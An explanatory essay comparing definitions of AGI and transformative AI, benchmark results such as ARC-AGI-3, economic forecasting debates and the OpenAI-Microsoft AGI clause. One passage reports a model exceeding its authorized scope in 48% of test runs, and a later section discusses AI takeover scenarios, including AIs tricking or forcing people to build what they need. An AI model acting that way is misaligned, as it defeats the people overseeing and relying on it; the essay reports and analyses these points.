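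The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 is closer to a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI private tests of each faculty, give people the same tests under the same conditions, and report what percentage of the people the AI outperformed. The result would be ten percentiles, with no overall score.

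Burnell and colleagues want to compare an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues, in their grid, compare it only with people who have the relevant skill. An AI could write Spanish better than 90% of American adults and still write it worse than most people who speak the language. It would score very well against a sample of American adults but fall short of Competent in the grid.

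The framework can't yet settle whether any particular model is AGI. The paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and also launched a hackathon to build the missing tests. Burnell and colleagues say that even an AI at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no sample captures the full range of human ability.

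### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and 32 coauthors define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing how people's results on many mental tests correlate. Most modern intelligence tests are based on this theory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

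| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation, so it scored 7 out of 10.

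Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, 12 from handling images and sound, and one from general knowledge. The graded version of GPT-4 couldn't handle images or sound at all. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, which the test measures with tasks such as recalling the name of someone the AI met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

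A total can hide a failure like this. An AI that scores 9 out of 10 on each of the ten abilities totals 90, and so does one that scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on memory storage. But the second would start every day knowing nothing about the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the totals with other kinds of average, on the grounds that an extreme weakness in one ability impairs the whole. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the product, the first AI in the example would still get 90% but the second would get zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also get zero, which hides all the progress between them. No average solves this problem, so it is better to look at the separate scores.

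To forecast AGI from these scores, a forecaster has to judge when researchers will solve the problem of memory storage, which can't be estimated from the total. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and its total was 30 points higher. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, which puts AGI in early 2029. But the score for memory storage didn't change between the two models, and if that trend continued, AGI would never arrive.

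People score the AIs by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. The score also omits six abilities that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts in one version of the underlying theory, including touch, smell, movement and specialized professional knowledge. Without that professional knowledge, an AI with 100 points would resemble a capable new employee who still had to learn the job. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

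They are also wary of "capability contortions", in which an AI uses one strength to make up for a weakness. An AI that can't store lasting memories might, for instance, keep months of documents in its working memory. They consider this inefficient and think it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. The choice between the two approaches had a large effect on the results of ARC-AGI-3.

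### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A high score on a familiar task can just reflect extensive training on similar tasks. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, therefore counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything people can, just as efficiently.

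ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI that needs fewer actions than that has learned the level from less experience than a typical successful player.

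In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The games were the same. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can keep from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew long. A person playing under the Standard harness's limits would have to stop every few moves and resume from a notebook.

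Memory made more difference than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter harness, which had better memory, but 62.7% with reasoning at maximum in the Standard harness. In games Astra solved in both harnesses, the runs with better memory also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were 3.66 times as fast.

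OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With its reasoning retained and its conversations condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. But many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did too.

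Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But someone who wants to know whether an AI can learn as efficiently as a person should probably give more weight to the 99.9% score. People remember why they made their last move without writing it down, so Astra's situation is closer to a person's when the harness preserves its reasoning.

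Burnell and colleagues say a drawback of this approach is that the intelligence testers attribute to a model depends on the harness around it. They compare this to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The analogy seems to fit better with a third setup that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra could run its own code and built maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. The human players had no such tools. A forecasting question based on ARC-AGI-3 would have to name the harness, since "as efficiently as a human" doesn't specify one.

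Before launching the test, ARC Prize thought AIs might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. Efficiency was less of an obstacle than it expected. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The comparison slightly favors people because the baseline leaves out those who failed to finish a level, but it also helps Astra by counting only experience within the game, not what Astra learned in training.

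ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, so it didn't change its standard after the result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. More seriously, the definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, which no finite set of games can test. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

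### TED-AI and the weight on "virtually all"

Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term TED-AI in December 2024, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, for the point when human mental work becomes obsolete. A TED-AI must strictly outperform top experts at virtually all tasks that people can do remotely. It must also work at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use only AI that was available by January 2023, because otherwise they could hand the whole task to the AI being tested and match it.

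The AI Futures Project's version mentions neither speed nor cost, but both versions use the phrase "virtually all", which matters because AI is much better at some tasks than others. One reader of Greenblatt's post argued that by the time an AI beat experts at its weakest tasks, it would be vastly superhuman at most of the rest. The date of TED-AI would then depend almost entirely on the few tasks AI is worst at, and on whether a forecaster can ignore them and still count the AI as beating experts at "virtually all" tasks.

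Another reader gave the example of engineers deep in the supply chain for AI chips, who know their own operations in great detail. An AI might be able to take over such a job after learning from the engineers for a month, but not on its first day. If the job wasn't important enough, people might not spend a month teaching the AI. TED-AI could therefore arrive long after AI had overtaken people at everything that mattered.

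Greenblatt replied that his original definition had underspecified this. He now uses TED-AI to mean an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, setting aside job-specific experience. This is a good reply, because lacking that experience is weak evidence of lacking general ability. Even a brilliant engineer would struggle on the first day at a new company.

The new definition makes the objection much weaker for an AI that learns quickly, but not for one with a general weakness. Suppose an AI loses to experts at 60 of 1,000 remote tasks. If it loses 50 of them only because it doesn't know the particular workplace, the new definition excludes those 50 and the AI's win rate rises from 94% to 99%, so it matters little where exactly "virtually all" begins. If it instead loses those 50 because it can't remember anything from one week to the next, the new definition still counts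 them, as it should, and the AI's win rate stays at 94%.

The reply also makes the definition depend on how long the AI gets to learn a job. The reader who brought up the chip engineers mentioned a forecasting model by Tom Davidson that gives organizations a year to adapt their work to AI. The reader thought a year was too long when milestones may be only months apart. A forecasting question could set limits, for example by allowing a month of learning and requiring the AI to win at 95% of tasks. These numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but people would know what they were forecasting.

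TED-AI also differs from the superhuman AI researcher more than their names suggest. Greenblatt wishes he had included the fully automated researcher as a separate, probably lower level, because TED-AI has to overcome every human advantage, including in vision. An AI could do all of AI research while being worse than an expert at reading X-rays.

### One model under five definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because it is very strong in several fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the best performance yet in software engineering, science and professional work, among other areas, and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These results are self-reported and mostly compare Astra with other models. The verdicts in the table are unofficial judgments based on this evidence and ARC Prize's results.

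| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Whether physical work counts, and how Astra compares with workers in real jobs |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Probably | Which tasks count, and whether learning new skills is compulsory |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, unless it can store lasting memories | A full grading of all ten abilities |
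| Chollet | In the ARC-AGI-3 games, yes; for "any skill", not shown | The choice of harness, and tests outside games |
| TED-AI | No | Evidence that it beats top experts in nearly every field |

It is still unclear whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because doing well on professional tests isn't the same as outperforming people at most paid work. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized scope in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. That result is relevant to whether people could let Astra work autonomously, but not to whether it does a job better than the people who do it now.

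Competent AGI is the easiest of the five to reach. Astra would only have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it could qualify despite a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is stricter about weaknesses, because an AI with no lasting memory can't score above 90, however good it is at mathematics. Astra kept its reasoning during a game in ARC-AGI-3, but that isn't evidence that it would remember the game a week later.

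TED-AI is the milestone Astra most clearly failed to reach. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when TED-AI would arrive, so the group evidently didn't think Astra had reached it. A prediction of Competent AGI for 2026 could therefore be right even if TED-AI takes another decade.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. He alone chose and scored the definitions, so others might have scored them differently. He found no support for the claim under Chollet's definition, at a time when the best competition entry on an ARC-AGI test had reached 24%. Astra's results make that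 verdict much less secure, though they don't reverse it.

Agreeing on a definition would separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about words, but it wouldn't resolve them all. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition. For a forecaster who wants to know when AI could do without people, the amended TED-AI is the best of the five, because testing it means looking for tasks where an employer would still choose a person. Competent AGI can arrive while many such tasks remain, and an AI with a perfect Hendrycks score might still have to learn every job it took.

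## The case for forecasting economic and social change

The five definitions applied above to GPT-6 Astra all describe what an AI can do. An AI could meet any of them before it had changed anything outside the company that built it, so some forecasters prefer to predict when AI will change the economy and society. In 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by its consequences because he was comparing the causes a funder might support by how many people they affect and how deeply.

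In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who came across this definition imagined a much smaller change than he intended. They had probably heard a lot about a coming "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something more modest. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

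### Stand-ins for transformative AI

Nobody can quickly check whether the original definition has been met, since historians might need decades to agree that a change was that large. Forecasters have mostly predicted the dates of other events, which they expect to cause the transition or accompany it.

Karnofsky listed three things that would probably qualify as transformative AI. One is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Another, the job test, is AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at about human cost. The third is technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it drove the transition directly. His list mixes ability with effect, since AI that could do most jobs would count even if no employer used it.

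In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, asked the narrower question of when an AI project could first afford the computing power to train a "transformative model". She defined this as a single model whose copies would together affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, Cotra first estimated how much computing the training would take, treating the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Her estimates ran from about 10^28 arithmetic operations, based on what a brain does between birth and age 32, to about 10^41, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to intermediate estimates that assume an artificial neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. She then projected when a project could pay for that much computing,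 allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and budgets of up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The calculation gave about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra chose 2050 as her median. None of its steps concerns how an economy would respond to the AI. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors even with a somewhat different definition of TAI. Her median is therefore an estimate of when the computing power would become affordable. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on computing and algorithms have moved the central estimates of such forecasting models to around 2030. The revised estimates still concern when developers could train the AI, not how quickly anyone would use it.

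According to Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Cotra's report defines TAI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. An economy that grows by 25% a year doubles in about three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. For much of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. AI that could do people's work, including inventing, might restart this loop and make such fast growth possible, because companies can build chips much faster than populations grow.

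A reader of Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, raised several problems with defining TAI by growth. One is that the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, the usual dates of the Industrial Revolution, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so by that measure the computer age has already had the larger effect. The tenfold threshold partly avoids this problem because it is about how much growth speeds up. Tripling in 80 years takes growth of about 1.4% a year and growing thirtyfold takes about 4.3%, which is about three times as fast and well short of the tenfold threshold.

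The reader's other objections are harder to answer. Economists might be unable to say how much of an acceleration was due to software rather than to everything else that changed with it. More importantly, an economy could grow by 1% a year for 150 years and still end up under the permanent control of AIs, or of a few people who used AIs to fix their own values in place. That outcome would surely be transformative, but it would not meet the growth threshold. The version of the threshold that the reader quotes also assumes that people use the software everywhere and that using it is profitable, so it sets aside slow adoption, the main reason many economists doubt that the growth will come.

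Karnofsky's later blog forecasts use another stand-in, AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In 2021 he gave this more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Davidson later built a model of takeoff, which Sarma and colleagues describe. It estimates that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI would take a few years to go from helping researchers slightly to replacing them.

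| Stand-in | What the forecast dates or measures | How it can differ from the original definition |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's job test | AI able to do most of the jobs of 2016 at human cost | Employers might not use the AI |
| Cotra's biological anchors | The year a project can afford to train a transformative model | The training might fail, or a cheaper method might work earlier |
| Tenfold faster growth | World output growing by 20–30% a year | Society could change completely while growth stayed slow |
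| Karnofsky's science test | AI able to automate everything needed to speed up science | Laws or shortages might delay the resulting technologies |
| Davidson's takeoff model | The years between slight help with research and full replacement of researchers | It gives a length of time, and needs a starting date from elsewhere |

Even a forecast that uses the original wording may not predict a change that people would notice by the stated date. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Muehlhauser explains that he and his colleagues didn't necessarily expect the full impact by then, only a decent chance that it would be more or less locked in.

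### Why the effects might take decades

Economic effects don't follow automatically from AI abilities, and tests of ability don't yet let forecasters estimate even roughly when those effects will come. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two tests of paid work that gave very different impressions in March 2026. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks that took people seven hours on average, experts judged GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. In Scale AI's Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best AI matched the human standard on 4.17% of projects. A forecaster could have concluded from GDPval that layoffs were imminent and from the Remote Labor Index that they were far off. Developers have released stronger models since, but forecasters still have to decide which test resembles a job.

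The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that transformative effects will take decades. Part of their case rests on reliability. Tawil reports their finding that nearly two years of fast progress in ability brought only modest gains in reliability, and points out that an AI that is right 99% of the time may still need a person to check everything it does. If a report takes an analyst an hour to write and 40 minutes to check, an AI that writes it instantly saves 20 minutes, and the saving grows only when the analyst trusts the AI enough to check less.

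Adoption also depends on changes that have little to do with the AI. Companies have to redesign how work passes between people, regulators have to approve new uses, and someone has to accept liability for mistakes. Companies first spend heavily on reorganizing and training, and the gains show up in the statistics only later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. The standard example is American factories, which took decades to benefit from electricity. Sarma and colleagues also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favored the countries that spread a technology through their economies, which weren't always the ones that invented it. If he is right, a government worried about its rivals should forecast diffusion as well as invention.

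Workplace evidence so far fits slow diffusion better than fast diffusion. A Danish study found minimal effects on the labor market up to early 2024. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers were slower with AI, although they thought it had sped them up. Some evidence suggests a larger effect. In November 2025, Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Tawil notes that other researchers dispute whether AI has had much effect on jobs.

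But this evidence doesn't establish how fast later systems will spread. Electricity also had no measurable effect on productivity for decades, so a small effect today is consistent with AI being either a minor technology or a major one at an early stage. The studies of GPT-4 and of Denmark also concern systems far weaker than those now on sale. They are good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2024, but they provide little evidence about the 2030s.

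### Whether capable AI would speed its own adoption

The fast uptake of ChatGPT, which people who expect fast diffusion usually cite first, is weak evidence because opening an account is much easier than reorganizing a company. Their better argument is that the AI itself could remove the obstacles. Factory owners in 1900 had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, but an AI as capable as a good employee could learn how a particular office works, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. A company that refused to use it might lose business to one that did. Some professionals charge more than $1,000 an hour, so the savings could be very large.

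This would help most where the obstacles are a lack of knowledge and the effort required. An AI might write an excellent application to a regulator, but the regulator could still take two years to decide, and voters could demand a ban. The argument also assumes that the AI already has abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to arrive slowly, such as learning on the job and working reliably without supervision. The two sides disagree about AI's abilities as well as its diffusion, though they often present the dispute as being only about diffusion.

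Diffusion may matter much less inside the AI industry. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, argues that once AI had the necessary abilities, regulation, habit and physical constraints would delay adoption there by at most a couple of years. AI companies are lightly regulated, keen to adopt new technology and already automating their own research. If this is right, AI could transform AI research while hospitals and law firms were still preparing to adopt it.

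TAI could arrive before AGI under a strict definition of AGI. In many versions of Davidson's takeoff model, AI that does only part of the work speeds up everything else, so the world has already changed substantially by the time AI reaches full human ability.

Without robots, physical work limits how much AI can raise economic growth. Epoch AI had GPT-4o classify the tasks in American jobs and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Suppose, very roughly, that every task takes the same time and that the economy needs all of them in fixed proportions. If AI did all the remote tasks, people could spend their whole day on the other 66% and produce about 1.5 times as much. Over ten years, that would add about four percentage points a year to growth. That would be an extraordinary boom, but far below the 20–30% in Cotra's threshold. To reach that range, AI would also have to design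 and run robots that do the physical work, or make discoveries that raised output in some other way.

Most published forecasts are lower still. According to Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, several well-known studies project that AI will add around 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. The most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios has GDP 32% higher by 2030. If the whole gain came within three years, it would amount to about 10% a year, half the lower end of Cotra's range. An economist who calls that scenario transformative means a much smaller change than Cotra did.

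### Jobs and growth can change separately

A forecaster who predicts AI's effects rather than its abilities still has to choose which effect to predict. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four automatic checkouts and one employee to watch them. If the shop sells as much as before, sales per worker quadruple and employment falls by three-quarters, but output doesn't change. If every industry did the same, unemployment would be catastrophic, yet a threshold based on economic growth would not be met.

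The economy could also be transformed without employment collapsing. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which continued growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work entirely to people. Growth then depends on the supply of computing power, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. Because people might still have jobs, that share would be a better indicator of the transformation than employment.

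Job losses are especially hard to forecast because, in the past, new work has appeared as old work disappeared. In 2018, 60% of jobs in the United States were in professions that hadn't existed in 1940. Tawil's "excited" group expects AI to create new jobs in the same way. His "alarmed" group replies that AI could learn the new jobs as quickly as people do, which is plausible only if AI becomes very general. A forecast of unemployment therefore depends on a forecast of AI's abilities.

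### A self-sufficient AI population

At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence proposed a milestone that would be reached when AIs, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This milestone does not depend on economic statistics or the meaning of "intelligence".

Besides good software, this would take robots that could repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To add chips, the robots would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch circuits into the wafers and build new data centers. In the long run the AIs would also have to find new materials and energy sources, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

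The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AIs could run power plants but people still did the work, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots in time after people were gone. Planned Obsolescence counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. Its author expects the AI industry to automate itself as soon as it can, and thinks that anyone who disagrees really disagrees about the future, and that the forecast ought to reveal this. For example, the author considers a self-sufficient AI population possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, which many people who say that AGI already exists would probably find absurd.

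The author is mainly interested in whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working, so the milestone is directly relevant to human extinction. It's less useful as a deadline for preventing a takeover because, as the author acknowledges, AIs might control the world while people still did essential physical work for them, or might trick or force people into building what they needed.

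Nobody would run the full test, and the author expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the remaining human workers are replaceable. Engineers could test parts of the system, for example by having AIs run a power station or a chip factory for a year without human help, but this wouldn't show that AIs could cope with the next century's problems. The milestone is easy to understand and hard to claim too early, but people could disagree for years about when it arrived.

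Other milestones that describe the consequences people care about most have similar problems. Some forecasters would use as milestones AI that could take over from humanity, AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that had doubled the pace of technological progress. Critics object that these events could happen at quite different times and that nobody knows how to confirm them. For example, someone who has been out of work for three years may be permanently unemployable or may find a job next month.

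Defenders accept that these milestones are vague but think the checkable alternatives are less useful. For example, a forecaster might predict when AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Researchers would still need another forecast to know how long they have to make AI safe. The date could also depend on the last 1% of jobs needed to reach that threshold, where employers may keep people because the law requires a responsible human or because clients want a personal relationship. Those jobs have little to do with safety. This is a good reason to plan around the vaguer events. But forecasters who can't agree on whether an event has happened can't learn whose prediction was better, so they also need checkable milestones along the way.

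### Which decisions depend on which milestone

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the milestone to the decision. They would base safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous system can cause harm before many people use it. They suggest that planners stop assuming long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research.

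The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar view from a discussion of AGI and global risk. Participants thought benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI could automate much of research and development, operate by itself for long periods, or affect the outcome of military conflicts. They wanted measures that were closer to real consequences than test scores but could be assessed before those consequences occurred.

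Sarma and colleagues argue that labor and education policy can rely more on observed effects, because jobs usually change more slowly than AI does. That advice is safe only if the lag is long. If companies adopted capable AI within a year or two, a government that waited for unemployment figures would have no time to design a program. Tawil therefore recommends collecting better data and running small trials of wage insurance and applied training now, since these would be useful under any of the three views he describes.

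*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of RAND war games in which participants advised the president of the United States. Their advice varied with how they defined AGI. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then asked for government support, saying that it had crossed a performance threshold for AGI. Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically credible before they could recommend anything.

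The definitions mattered because they affected how much time participants thought the government had to act. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants also disagreed because they had different worries. Those most worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China, while those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's.

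## The case against a single threshold called AGI

Before they could advise anyone, participants in RAND's war games had to judge a company's claim that it had crossed a performance threshold for AGI. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made much the same claim in real life. Some researchers think nobody can judge such a claim, because there is no single threshold to cross. They would drop the term "AGI", or at least have anyone who gives a date name a specific milestone.

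### Why some researchers would drop the term

Critics often complain that AGI has no agreed definition. Scientists often start with a loose term and tighten it as they learn more, but Aguilera Briones doubts that this will happen with AGI. He compares it to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as "art", which people use both to describe a thing and to judge it. Two critics can study the same object and still disagree about whether it is art. Similarly, when a research team claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Evidence can't settle which definition of AGI to use, even if it can settle whether a model meets a particular one.

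People who agreed on a list of abilities would still struggle to pick a date, because AI doesn't gain them all at once. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* treats breadth and level as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks it still hasn't arrived, since in his view a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet.

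Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He may well be right, but an AI that ran most of the economy could also fail at such things. A threshold is worth forecasting if something important changes when AI crosses it. If abilities arrive one at a time over a decade, little might change on the day AI masters the last of them.

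Some definitions also mix what AI can do with what happens in the economy. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. An AI could therefore move closer to AGI, or further away, without changing. Suppose translators earn 1% of all wages and AI makes translation almost free. In a test that weights tasks by current wages, the ability to translate would then add almost nothing to the AI's score.

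Transformative AI has a related problem, because by definition it has to cause the transition. Suppose the AI of 2027 could transform the economy within ten years if developers built nothing better, and the AI of 2028 could do it in one. The newer AI would cause the change, but the older one was already capable of it, so a forecaster could defend either year as the arrival date.

Vague terms also make it tempting to change what counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI decides when its arrival can be announced, which could affect company valuations, regulation and research budgets. He thinks a definition whose author profits from it makes a poor public standard, like a safety rule written by the company that has to follow it, even though the profit doesn't make the definition false. Anyone who adopts a definition should therefore ask who wrote it, who gains from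 it, who certifies the result and who may revise it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and that the field should pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. Forecasters could similarly ask when AI will reach each of several levels, in what order, and how far apart. The paper also suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a unifying goal, in case the field needs one. That may be a good aim for research, but as a milestone it would be even harder to check than AGI.

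### The AGI clause

For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The published definition of AGI at that time was the one in OpenAI's charter, which is much too loose for a contract. The reported figure of $100 billion in profit, from a 2023 agreement between the companies, was at least measurable.

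In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft didn't say in its announcement who would sit on the panel or what definition it would apply. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed.

Two months later they amended the agreement again, and the announcement by Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It says OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The table compares the terms described in the two announcements.

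| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
| License for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

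Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the clause is dead. They are clearly right about exclusivity and the revenue share, but the full contract could still refer to AGI in its terms on research methods, since the April announcement doesn't cover them.

The history gives critics of the term some support. Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, tried a profit threshold and then a panel, and ended up with calendar dates. But they also had commercial reasons to change the agreement. Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI had made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal. OpenAI would have wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies even if everyone had agreed on what AGI meant.

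### The claims of September 2026

By the time OpenAI released Astra on September 3, declaring AGI no longer affected the main payments between the companies. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and possibly to Astra.

He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI an "almost blurry" idea that people define differently, and said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.

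Brockman's colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu reports that around the same time, Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of 2026, while Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Chen's figure is hard to interpret without a definition of the remaining 20%. Information Age reports that Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

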